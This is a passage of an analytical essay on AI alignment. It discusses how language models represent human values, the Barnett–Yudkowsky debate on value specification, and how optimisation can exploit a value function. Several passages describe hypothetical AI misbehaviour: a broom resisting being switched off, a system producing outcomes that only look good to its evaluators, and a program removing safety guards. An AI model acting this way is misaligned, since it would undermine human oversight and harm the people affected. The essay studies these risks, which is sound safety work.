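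The researchers tried to predict these effects before training on any value. One method compared the written descriptions of the values. Another compared steering directions, computed for each value from the model's internal states on responses that supported or opposed it. Similarity between descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, while the best methods based on internal states reached 0.45. Even an ideal similarity measure could reach only about 0.89, because the similarity of two values is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

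Descriptions probably did badly because they include little detail about how to follow a value in a particular conversation. "Respect the user's choices" and "be warm" have few words in common, but a model may have learned both from the way supportive friends write. Training it on one could then strengthen the other. Comparing the text of the example responses, without using the model's internal states, also worked much better than comparing descriptions, so part of the improvement came from using examples and the rest from using internal states.

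The result suggests that value concepts are already linked before a developer trains a model towards any of them, and that these links partly determine what else the training changes. Training a model to be honest could also make it fairer, but other side effects could be harmful. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

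The pattern of similarities among the 66 values was also similar across models and training set-ups, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is some evidence for convergence, although the models had probably learned from much of the same text. It is weaker evidence that the pattern originated independently of goal training, because base models now often go through midtraining, which may already have included examples of how an assistant should behave.

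A correlation of 0.45 also leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest may come from a general association between all the values people expect of a polite assistant, rather than from links between specific pairs. Each scenario also forces a choice between two values, so a higher score for one usually means a lower score for another. The study therefore measures changes in priorities, and a model could rank fairness lower without any change in its concept of fairness.

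In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to the values. Models did so more often when the values in their set had more similar internal directions (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions was not significantly correlated with how often models returned (0.12). The pretrained links may therefore affect how firmly a model holds to new values, as well as which other values change.

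### Values with and without an instruction

A developer can also make a model express a value by instructing it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same internal mechanisms to express values with and without instruction. They studied ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and security, mainly in post-trained models.

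They collected a model's replies to thousands of real user questions, both with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. In each condition, they computed a steering direction from the replies that did and didn't express the value. This gave an "intrinsic" direction v<sub>int</sub> and a "prompted" direction v<sub>pr</sub> for each value. To find out what the intrinsic direction contributed on its own, they removed its overlap with the prompted one:

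$$v_{\text{int}} - \frac{\langle v_{\text{int}}, v_{\text{pr}} \rangle}{\langle v_{\text{pr}}, v_{\text{pr}} \rangle}\, v_{\text{pr}}$$

They did the same in reverse, then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each direction while it answered a values questionnaire on a six-point scale. The table gives the average increase in its scores across ten values and five languages.

| Direction | With the overlap | Without the overlap |
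|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.62 |

Most of the intrinsic direction's effect therefore depended on what it shared with the prompted one. The shared part also seems to carry the meaning of the values. Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The shared directions formed a broadly similar arrangement, but the differences between the intrinsic and prompted directions did not.

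For achievement, components specific to the intrinsic direction responded to descriptions of effort and overcoming setbacks, even when the text didn't name the value. For security, components specific to the prompted direction responded more to words such as "warning" and "threat". The part that an instruction added was similar across all ten values, and steering with it made the model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, so this part seems to concern following instructions in general.

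One concept of a value can therefore support two ways of acting on it, as we would expect if post-training often connects existing concepts to new behaviour. But Han and colleagues extracted their value directions from post-trained models, so the shared part might have formed during post-training. Extracting the same directions from the base versions would help settle whether it did.

### Whether a narrow reward could undo pretraining

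The delivery robot could ignore people because they didn't affect its reward, and MuZero learned a model that was reliable mainly for the moves it was likely to make. A language model trained for long enough on one narrow reward might similarly end up with representations that are reliable mainly for what affects that reward. Distinguishing a released promise from a broken one helps a model predict text, but it may not help the model earn a reward for closed sales.

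A distinction that the new goal doesn't need can still survive training if the reward doesn't affect the weights that encode it. It is at greater risk when those weights also matter for the new goal. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network, supervised fine-tuning can destroy a pretrained feature if the neurons that represent it already overlap enough with the feature needed for a new task. Fine-tuning can then turn those neurons towards the new feature. By analogy, a sales agent's concept of a promise may be at more risk than its concept of a glacier, because promises are close to what the company rewards.

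Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model, but this gives pretrained representations only limited protection. If the base model succeeds at a task with probability p, making it always succeed requires a divergence of at least −ln p from the base model. This is 0.69 nats if the base model succeeds half the time, but 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Long training on tasks that the base model almost never completes may therefore require large changes, even if reinforcement learning finds the closest solution.

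Behavioural evidence suggests that narrow training can do damage. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes training models on school mathematics problems with settings ranging from mild to aggressive. The further the models' predictions moved from the starting model's, the lower they scored on safety and helpfulness, although larger models lost less. These scores can't show whether training damaged the models' concept of harm or left it intact but unused.

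However, reinforcement learning on mathematics left most features in place in the models that Shi and colleagues studied. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues also found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model from Anthropic (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). A model can therefore have such concepts after post-training. But an assistant's training includes many conversations in which people's feelings matter, so its goal is much broader than closing sales.

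None of these experiments followed a concept of what people value through long training on a narrow reward. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models. In a direct test, researchers would train a base model to close sales and save copies during training. For each copy, they could apply the original probe for released promises, train a new one, and count how many examples the model needs to use the distinction correctly again.

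Goal training may be most likely to preserve some parts of a concept and weaken others. An AI sales agent still has to predict when customers will feel cheated, because angry customers cancel their orders, so the reward favors keeping that part of the concept. The agent has much less reason to keep track of promises to people who will never complain.

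## The argument that language models already understand human values

If someone asks a chatbot whether a sales agent is wrong to promise Friday delivery when the vans are already full, it will probably give a sensible answer. In a 2023 essay on GPT-4, Barnett argues that this ability makes one part of alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want) look easier than some researchers had expected.

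### What Barnett claims

Barnett's argument is about "value specification", the problem of producing a usable function that ranks outcomes as people would. He separates this from understanding human values, because a system that understood them perfectly could still lie about them or give no answer. Suppose a company is building a robot to care for an old man. The robot might be able to predict what he would want, but value specification requires a function that the company's engineers can consult whenever they like. Whether the robot would choose its actions because of that function's ranking is a separate question.

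Barnett says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, wrote for years that value specification would be hard, mainly because human values are complicated, and gave this as one reason to expect alignment to be hard. But GPT-4, he argues, can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and it gives its judgements when asked, in a form developers can read and use. He concludes that a value function about as good as human judgement is close, and that this part of the problem is therefore easier than MIRI had suggested.

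Barnett thinks a developer with a good value function would still have to get a machine to pursue it. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He also does not claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to be unable to understand people, although all three researchers initially thought he did.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pressed Barnett on how anyone would use the function, and Barnett endorsed a rough plan. Developers would ask a future language model whether each outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the reward for training a second system that acts in the world. The plan assumes developers can also make the second system adopt the intended objective. Barnett thought this general strategy had a better than even chance of working.

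*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, an essay on the optimistic side, advises developers "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Developers can follow this advice only if they can recognise bad actions in large numbers, which a value function would help them do. One reader of the essay pointed out that they must also be aiming for alignment.

Barnett's evidence about GPT-4 came mostly from asking it questions himself. The tests on Norm Bank and ETHICS support him on clear everyday cases, at least as judged by people like those who labelled the data.

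### The burning building and the cauldron

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the best-known text in this dispute, Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and that you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. You have a device called an Outcome Pump. Its tiny time machine resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so whatever you specify happens by some physically possible route.

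The pump can't take instructions in English, so you identify your mother from a photograph and set it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a regret button, and pressing it counts as a terrible outcome, but the easiest way to prevent you from pressing it is for a burning beam to fall on you.

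You wouldn't think to forbid these outcomes, because no human rescuer would consider them. You also want your mother to be unburned, free of trauma and still in contact with her family, not just alive. You would let the family dog die to save her, but you would rather it lived. Yudkowsky says that a finite description could capture all these judgements, but it would be long. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

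Soares made a related point in a 2017 talk, using a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom's program scores a full cauldron as 1 and an empty one as 0, then chooses the action with the highest expected score. If the program calculates a 99.9% chance that the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise that to 99.99%. This adds 0.0009 to the expected score, and the flood doesn't lower it. Preventing people from switching the broom off can also raise the expected score, since the cauldron might be less likely to stay full with the broom off. Soares's first diagnosis was that the objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

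GPT-4 seems to do much better than the pump or the broom. It normally follows the intention behind a request, and if asked to plan the mother's rescue, it probably wouldn't suggest blowing up the building.

### What the older texts claimed

In a note added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky says it was meant to show how much information human values contain, which matters because a developer would have to get that information into a superintelligence's goals. He denies that the essay was about the limits of AI, pointing out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and says he never meant that predicting human values would be the obstacle.

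Soares cites the abstract of his paper on value learning, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example, says it illustrated a gap in theory, namely that nobody could write down a simple formal goal that a powerful system could maximise to fill a bucket reliably and without serious side effects. He says MIRI never meant it as a prediction about when a machine could fill a bucket.

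Barnett also has good textual evidence. In the 2017 talk, Soares treated designing the objective and making the system pursue it as two separate, critical tasks. In the value-learning paper, he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would not be easy. Bensinger has since conceded that MIRI should have put more emphasis on the problem of getting a system to adopt an objective. He also says that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early.

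The texts therefore support Barnett's claim that MIRI considered value specification difficult. But the difficulty they describe is producing a function that remains safe when a powerful system maximises it. GPT-4's sensible answers are weak evidence about whether this can be done, because a chatbot answering questions isn't searching for the outcome that scores highest.

The clearest change GPT-4 made was to the expected order of events. In 2007, it was natural to think that only a superintelligence could extract a good account of human values from human data, and that such a system might be too dangerous to consult. GPT-4 could give a fairly good account and was safe to consult, which is good news regardless of what MIRI had said earlier.

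### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that getting something into an AI's predictive model is different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need good bearings, but better ones shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about building it. On this view, the complexity of human values still matters, because a large, detailed structure is harder to put into a system's preferences than a single yes-or-no fact.

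This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that GPT-4 makes alignment as a whole easy. It is weaker against Barnett, who had already said that getting a system to care was a separate problem. He claimed progress on producing a function that developers can use, and it is unclear where such a function fits in Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference.

The comparison with perpetual motion also assumes too much. Better bearings don't help build a perpetual motion machine because such a machine is impossible, but nobody has shown that giving an AI a chosen goal is impossible. If it is only very difficult, a good value function might help, for example by providing accurate feedback on millions of actions during training. Nobody knows yet whether that feedback would produce the right preferences, but developers would have a better chance with it than with a crude measure such as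 distance from a building.

### Phoning a stranger

Yudkowsky uses "complexity" to mean the length of the shortest description. Barnett's supporters can argue that a very short description now exists, because a program can ask a language model what is good. Bensinger answered that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up. That instruction is also short, but nobody thinks it makes alignment much easier.

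He is right that a short instruction proves little by itself. But a stranger on the telephone is a poor adviser for other reasons. She knows nothing about the decision, couldn't absorb all the relevant information, and would be too slow to consult about every step. These limits need not apply to a language model that is part of the deciding system. It could use the same knowledge that the system uses to work out the consequences of an action.

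A language model can make judgements much faster than a person, who would need more than 80 years of full-time work to make ten million at one minute each. Bensinger suggested that producing huge numbers of new judgements might be a benefit, and asked Barnett whether he had that in mind. Barnett said it might help, but that his argument was only about how hard specification had turned out to be.

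Putting the language model inside the deciding system also has the disadvantage that further training can distort the model's concepts. Suppose a company trains one network both to judge sales tactics and to close sales, and the sales training gradually distorts its concept of a promise. Its judgements and its behaviour might then go wrong together, and the company would see no disagreement between them. A separate copy whose weights never change would avoid this, but it would lack anything the agent learned later.

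The shortness of the instruction matters even less for which goal a system ends up with. As a model learns more about the world, almost everything in the world becomes easier to point to, including the wrong goals. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its chance of being the one learned. If it takes 40 bits to point to what people value and 30 to point to what they will approve of when asked, the second goal is favoured by a factor of

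$$2^{40-30} = 1024$$

A better world model that shortened both descriptions by ten bits would leave this factor unchanged. So human values must become easier to describe relative to other goals that would earn the same reward, not just easier to describe in absolute terms. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

GPT-4 also does not show that human values are simple. Yudkowsky has traced those values to evolution, and the human genome holds less than one gigabyte of information. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. A model that size could represent a very complicated set of values with plenty of room left over. It would be more surprising if a tiny model judged outcomes well. Barnett has since said his main point was that developers now have an explicit representation of human values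 that takes few resources to use, not that those values are simple.

### Which part of value is hard to specify

Soares argued that Barnett was looking at the wrong part of the problem. He said it is easy to work out that someone should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but hard to identify what would be worth having even if a very powerful system pursued it as far as possible. A person's answers to moral dilemmas contain little information about what would meet that standard. Thoughtful people might build a wonderful future if they had centuries to deliberate, but nobody could infer that future from their present answers to a questionnaire.

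Barnett replied that GPT-4's understanding of morality goes well beyond cases like flat tyres. He said that if ordinary people can identify what is robustly worth pursuing, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares denied that ordinary people can do this, at least directly and in a form that one could safely give to a superintelligence, but he didn't dispute the comparison between them and GPT-4.

He thought careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a process instead of an outcome. They might ask a system to find out what people would want after long reflection. But he warned against using a language model's picture of people in place of the people themselves, since small errors in how it models human reflection could grow into large errors about what to aim for. Suppose Ana would conclude after years of reflection that she had owed her brother more than she admitted. A model trained mostly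 on angry letters written during family quarrels might predict that she would stay angry.

Barnett asked for a specific ability that people have and models would still lack in, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the then-upcoming multimodal models to think of the indirect approach on their own. He admitted that this would only loosely test the ability he cared about. A model could fail to invent a philosophical idea and still recognise a bad outcome described to it.

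Soares and Barnett are closer on specification than they first appear. Soares says value learning isn't very hard if the indirect approach works, and that most of the difficulty of alignment lies in aiming an AI at any chosen goal. He and Barnett still differ over how good the function has to be. Barnett notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere set a low bar for success, roughly that the AI should not kill everyone. An ordinary person's judgement seems good enough to reject a plan that would kill everyone, as long as she understands what the plan would do.

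### When a system searches for high scores

A person evaluating a plan may not understand it, because the plans that reach her won't be a random sample. If a powerful system searches for plans that a value function rates highly, it will tend to find plans that the function overrates. How much harm this does depends on the kind of errors the function makes.

Suppose each plan's score S is its true value V plus an independent error E, and that V and E both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then a plan with score S has an average true value of

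$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, S$$

where σ<sub>V</sub> and σ<sub>E</sub> measure how widely values and errors vary. If both are 1, half of any high score is error. The best-scoring plan out of 1,000 has an average true value of about 2.3, and the best out of a million has about 3.4. The function overrates the winning plan both times, but searching harder still produces better plans. With errors like these, ordinary judgement would be quite useful.

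Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the function rates above everything else. A search through N plans will find at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N$$

The chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% for 1,000 plans and nearly 100% for a million. A developer who checked the function on 500 randomly chosen plans would have a 95% chance of seeing no such mistake. So a function can match people's judgments in almost every ordinary test and still be dangerous to maximise.

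The mother's rescue shows how such an error could arise. A language model would reject a plan that threw her out of the building. But a capable system might find a plan that keeps her son happy by simulating a phone call in her voice, and describe it so that it reads like a successful rescue. Soares recalls that Yudkowsky was worrying about this kind of case long before GPT-4. An AI that was unsure whether its goal was what people value or what they approve of could test this by producing an outcome that only looks good and seeing how people rate it.

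Kokotajlo raised a similar problem for Barnett's plan. Suppose training succeeds, and the second system aims for whatever the language model would rate highly when working normally. The system later reads a research paper containing a harmful string of text that the language model rates very highly. It would then have a reason to produce that text, even if its training had ended long before.

Barnett accepts that a human-level specification could contain strange bugs that appear only under extreme optimisation, and he counts supervising systems more capable than people as a separate unsolved problem. His value function might therefore be adequate for training systems of roughly human ability, where he expects it to be most useful, but inadequate for a superintelligence. Developers could also limit the search, for example by considering only plans similar to those people already use. They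 would lose some excellent plans but avoid many that nobody knows how to judge.

### Whether values come early

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a separate argument in late 2023. Children learn the basic values of their society within a few years, so those values can't be very complicated. Language models already judge many moral situations sensibly but are nowhere near able to overpower humanity. Belrose and Pope therefore expect an AI to learn human values well before it becomes dangerous, and to base its decisions on them because they are so easy to learn. An AI that acquired good values early might help its developers preserve them as it became more capable.

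This argument goes further than Barnett's because it predicts what the system will care about. One critic objected that their examples concern moral evaluation and finding a simple moral rule, which are different from caring. Pope replied that the argument was about the order in which a system learns concepts and how easily it can connect human values to its decisions. The critic accepted this but pointed out that the examples still showed only evaluation.

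The objection seems right as far as the evidence goes. Models do learn some human concepts early, as OLMo-7B's categories showed, but they also learn early how swindlers write and what flatters people. When later training rewards a model for pleasing customers, the concept of what customers like to hear is as available as the concept of what is good for them, and may be more closely connected to the reward.

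Children aren't a clear precedent either, because they don't learn values only by reading about them. They have feelings of their own, depend on other people for years, and find out what it is like when somebody breaks a promise to them. That may be much of the reason they come to care, and predictive training on text has no obvious counterpart to it.

Researchers could test the early-learning argument by saving copies of a base model at several stages of pretraining, giving each the same goal training, and then comparing how the copies act when pleasing people and helping them require different actions. If the copies that made good moral judgements before that training helped people more reliably than copies that were equally capable in other ways, that would suggest that learning values early affects what a system later pursues. If all the copies learned to please, that would count against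 Belrose and Pope.

### Where the argument depends on goal-independence

Unlike his historical claim, Barnett's claim about GPT-4's judgement depends on how language models represent concepts, though less than one might expect. GPT-4 had been through post-training, and a value function is equally usable whether its knowledge came from predicting text or from later training on human preferences.

Goal-independence matters more for the conclusion that specification is easy. If developers had needed people to label billions of outcomes, GPT-4's judgement would have been expensive to produce, and they might have had to repeat the work for every new purpose. They avoided that expense because much of the relevant knowledge seems to form during predictive training, before anyone has a value function in mind. The conclusion therefore relies on goal-independence in the origin sense, and the moral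 judgements that researchers have elicited from base models are fairly good evidence for goal-independence in that sense.

To guide a powerful system, the function must also be accurate for outcomes that nobody has written about, because the system will consider them. The evidence for this is much weaker. Some of Barnett's critics add that the most useful goals for an early superintelligence would be unusual, such as having little impact on the world or accepting correction, and that ordinary people don't have these values. But people do write about caution, restraint and following instructions, so a language model can learn related ideas from its training text. It may still fail to extend those ideas to a machine that can do far more than any person.

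If developers build the deciding system from the same language model, the model's knowledge of values must also persist while they train it to act. The early-learning argument depends most on this, since learning human values first would be of little use if later training taught the system to ignore them. Convergence matters only if the deciding system learned its concepts another way, such as from reward alone, because it might then describe outcomes in terms that a language model couldn't assess.

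### The dispute since 2023

Neither side has changed its position much. In his 2024 comments, Yudkowsky still called it a mistake to infer from GPT-4 that alignment is hugely easy. He sees nothing very hopeful in a system that uses its knowledge of people to predict what they would write. In the winter of 2024–25, Barnett wrote that he hadn't changed his mind about the content of his essay, though he regretted wording it so carelessly that many people misread it. He now puts more weight on the practical use of the value function, which can give clear and fairly accurate feedback during training in place of the poor substitutes developers would otherwise use.

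A more recent essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, takes a position between the two, comparing AI motivations with image recognition. Image models classify pictures in somewhat inhuman ways and can be fooled by small changes that wouldn't fool a person, but they may be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike their training data. AI systems with strange motivations might also be reliable enough. If so, a value function wouldn't have to match human judgement everywhere to be useful.

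The comparison is weaker when something is searching for the errors. Photographs of stop signs aren't usually chosen because they will be misread, but a system trained to earn high scores does, in effect, search for outcomes that its evaluator misjudges. The essay is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that systems with alien drives could reliably turn down chances to gain power over people, but it calls relying on this "extremely dangerous". It says that developers who have to rely on it with early systems should move quickly to an arrangement that doesn't depend on it.

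## How a system can understand a value and not act on it

In a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, the narrator asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up sitting in a heap of ashes. Bensinger's explanation is that the superintelligence understood the wish but had no goal that gave it a reason to grant it. The narrator rules out three other explanations because a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody built it to hate him.

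Bensinger was answering the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine that confused "maximise human pleasure" with putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about the rest of the world to become dangerous. Bensinger agrees that a powerful machine would know the difference. But he objects that programmers have to write the goal for an early version of the machine, which he calls the seed, when neither they nor the seed understand human values in detail. The seed then improves itself in whatever way serves that goal. When it later works out what the programmers meant, the original goal still determines how it uses that knowledge.

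The programmers could tell the seed to adopt better values once it is clever enough to identify them, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, with criteria for recognising better values. If the criteria are wrong, the machine will give itself the wrong values. Bensinger accepts that a machine built to care about its programmers' true intentions would be safe, but says that anyone who could build one would already have solved the problem.

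One of Loosemore's defenders proposed a machine with two goals, to understand English and to obey the instruction "be friendly". It would learn the details of friendliness as its English improved. This reasonably describes a good assistant, but most of the difficulty is in making the machine obey. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore's side, people's dissatisfaction matters to a machine only if someone has programmed it to matter. If the machine can exploit flaws in that programming, the dissatisfaction won't constrain it much.

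Readers still disagree about what the genie does wrong. Some cite the essay as a warning about machines that know their instructions and ignore them. Barnett, who argues that GPT-4 made value specification look easier, reads it as a warning about machines that follow a badly written goal too exactly. The text supports both readings because the genie ignores the spoken wish and follows its programmed goal.

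The story of the seed doesn't apply directly to language models, because nobody writes their goals in code. But the distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it doesn't depend on hand-written goals. A model could have accurate beliefs about people's wishes that play no part in how it chooses its actions, however training shaped that choice. The essay shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

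### Contraception

Soares (2015) points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that gave them their desires, but their desires don't change. *humans aren't fitness maximizers* adds that we wouldn't particularly care even if evolution could shout at us to stick to our genes, though it also says that evolution can't want anything.

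Some people object to contraception because they believe sex has a natural purpose, but they usually believe God gave it that purpose. This fits Soares's point, since the designer's intention affects them only because they care about the designer.

*A lot of people want kids*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that although many people want children, very few try to have as many as possible. A man who wanted to maximise his descendants would pay to donate sperm, but sperm banks have to pay their donors.

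A stronger objection is that AI training differs from evolution. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* points out that evolution keeps changing what it selects for, while someone training an image classifier rewards the same thing throughout. An AI should therefore be more likely to do what its developers selected for.

Evolution and AI training also differ in the order of events. People had desires for food and sex long before anyone had the concept of reproductive fitness, so evolution couldn't make them want fitness as such. By the time post-training begins, a language model can already represent what people want, so post-training could make its choices depend on that concept. The contraception example shows that someone can understand a purpose without adopting it, but these differences make it weak evidence about how often AI training will fail.

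The order matters for another reason. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent's existing values can make it unwilling to learn new ones or likely to manipulate the process. If he is right, developers should try to give a system good values before it acquires others, which is easier if the relevant concepts form early.

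### One predictor, three plans

Suppose a furniture workshop uses a program to plan its operations. One part, the predictor, estimates the probability that the workers would approve of each plan. Another part chooses a plan.

| Plan | Predicted approval | Chairs per day |
|---|---|---|
| Normal shifts | 0.95 | 10 |
| Long shifts with short breaks | 0.60 | 20 |
| Saws without safety guards | 0.05 | 40 |

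The program removes the guards if it maximises output, and chooses normal shifts if it maximises predicted approval. The predictor is identical in both cases, so the program predicts the workers' objections just as well when it removes the guards. A linear probe would find the same information in the predictor, and the predictor would get the same score on a test about the workers' opinions.

A program could also give approval some weight w alongside output, and choose the plan with the highest value of

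$$\text{chairs} + w \times \text{approval}$$

With w = 30, normal shifts score 38.5, long shifts score 38 and unguarded saws score 41.5, so the program still removes the guards. Once w rises above 33.3, it switches to normal shifts. No value of w makes it choose long shifts. A program that gives approval a small weight may therefore act the same as one that gives it no weight.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on their book's website, that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily "95 percent nice", and that giving it some good values doesn't guarantee people a share of the future. In their most extreme example, a superintelligence has every human value except a taste for novelty and repeats the same "best" day for ever. The workshop example supports a weaker conclusion, because small changes to the numbers make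 compromise possible. If the workers' approval of long shifts were 0.80, the program would choose long shifts for any weight between about 27 and 67.

Predicted approval can also affect the choice when the program's only goal is to make chairs. Suppose the workers can refuse a plan, and the predicted approval is the probability that they accept it. The expected output is then 9.5 chairs for normal shifts, 12 for long shifts and 2 for unguarded saws, so the program now chooses long shifts. It would remove the saw guards if the workers could no longer refuse, which means this choice is not evidence that it has begun to care about them.

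### When people approve of something bad

A program that maximises approval can still do harm. Suppose a new glue would let the workshop make 30 chairs a day, but its fumes cause lung disease twenty years later. The program predicts the disease, which the workers don't know about. They like the glue because it makes their work easier, so the program predicts an approval of 0.97 and selects it.

The prediction is correct, since the workers would approve, but approval is the wrong thing to maximise. This differs from the earlier problem, where a search finds plans that a value function overrates. The next table compares three programs, assuming that normal shifts are best for the workers' health.

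| What the program maximises | Workers can't refuse | Workers can refuse | Workers can refuse, and the glue is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Unguarded saws | Long shifts | New glue |
| Approval | Normal shifts | Normal shifts | New glue |
| Workers' health | Normal shifts | Normal shifts | Normal shifts |

Someone who had never tested the programs with the glue couldn't tell the one that maximises approval from the one that maximises health.

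The owners could instead use the approval that workers would give if they had all the program's information. This would rule out the glue, but it would be harder to check, because the owners can only ask workers who lack that information. And well-informed people can still approve of something wrong, particularly when other people suffer for it.

Soares discusses a related proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001: train one system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build another to produce as much of it as possible. Soares argues that the second system would mass-produce cheap animatronic figures that look happy. Nearly everything that has ever looked happy in a human way has been a person of ordinary size, so a goal based on looking happy includes no requirement about size or moral worth. The system could most easily maximise the count by making the figures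 tiny, and such figures would have little or no moral worth because they only imitate happiness.

The designer could require real people, but then the system might drug them. If the designer banned drugs, the system might stimulate their brains directly. Each rule blocks one route, and the system keeps searching for others. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw in his proposal.

### Can a person judge that something is wrong and not care?

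Philosophers have long discussed a human counterpart to the program that removes the guards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the "amoralist" as someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to make moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. An amoralist might agree that she ought to visit her sick brother but feel no inclination to go.

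Some philosophers deny that this is possible. Motivational internalism, as Bromwich (2013) states it, says that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists disagree, and point to psychopaths and people with depression as examples of people who can make such judgements without being motivated. *Metaethics* (Finlay, 2012) explains that, for externalists, a moral judgement motivates someone only if she also has a relevant desire. Other philosophers think some beliefs can motivate by themselves, or that moral judgements are neither ordinary beliefs nor ordinary desires.

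Internalists and externalists often disagree about how to describe the amoralist. According to *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, internalists say that we are reluctant to credit someone with a moral judgement if she has no motivation to act on it, while externalists reply that we can easily conceive of someone who makes a moral judgement without that motivation.

Internalism links motivation to the judgement "I ought to do this", and a system can predict human judgements without making any of its own. Internalism therefore doesn't imply that a machine that can predict what people consider right will want to do it. An anthropologist can accurately predict which foods a community will consider disgusting and still eat them. Similarly, an internalist could say that the program that removes the guards can predict that the workers would call this wrong, but has never judged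 that it ought not to do it.

Even if a machine made sincere moral judgements, internalism implies only that it would have some motivation to act on them. A person can be motivated to keep a promise and still break it because she wants the money more. Similarly, a weight of 5 on approval gives the system in the workshop some motivation, but the guards still come off.

### Studies of psychopathy

People with psychopathic traits are an imperfect test of whether someone can understand morality without caring about it. An early study by the psychologist James Blair concerned the difference between moral and conventional wrongs. Hitting a classmate seems wrong even if the teacher allows it, whereas talking in class is wrong only if a rule forbids it. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports Blair's finding that psychiatric patients with a legal diagnosis of psychopathic disorder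 had difficulty making this distinction. Taken alone, that finding would suggest that they lack understanding as well as concern.

Aharoni and colleagues later told their participants that half of the wrongs in the test were moral and half conventional. People who scored higher for psychopathy overall were no worse at telling the two apart, but those who scored higher on its emotional component were worse. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers. *Psychopaths and blame*, which discusses the study, suggests that intelligent people can pick up the patterns in how others use moral words. A language model learns moral words in a similar way.

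Other research distinguishes moral judgment from moral choice. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports this difference, though it also notes that earlier studies of moral dilemmas had contradictory results. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, some researchers think people with psychopathic traits can tell right from wrong but aren't motivated enough to act accordingly. People with these traits also seem to find moral conflicts less unpleasant than others do.

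People with psychopathic traits may still have some gaps in moral understanding. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* treated causing someone distress separately from causing physical harm, and found that psychopathy affected some moral judgements. It argues that standard dilemmas miss this because people can answer them by reasoning about abstract principles. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, some American online workers were asked whether they themselves found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. Psychopathic traits seemed to be associated with differences in both personal standards and understanding of society's standards.

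Psychopathy suggests that understanding and motivation can vary separately to some extent, though it isn't a clear case of complete understanding without concern. It also suggests that people may learn part of what they know about harm through feeling. Someone who has rarely been afraid may have to work out from other people's behaviour why frightening a child is cruel. A language model can read millions of descriptions of fear, which may make up for some of this, but it would miss whatever people feel and never write down.

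### Goals and the agent's own concepts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. One critic disputes the thesis using semiotics, the theory of signs.

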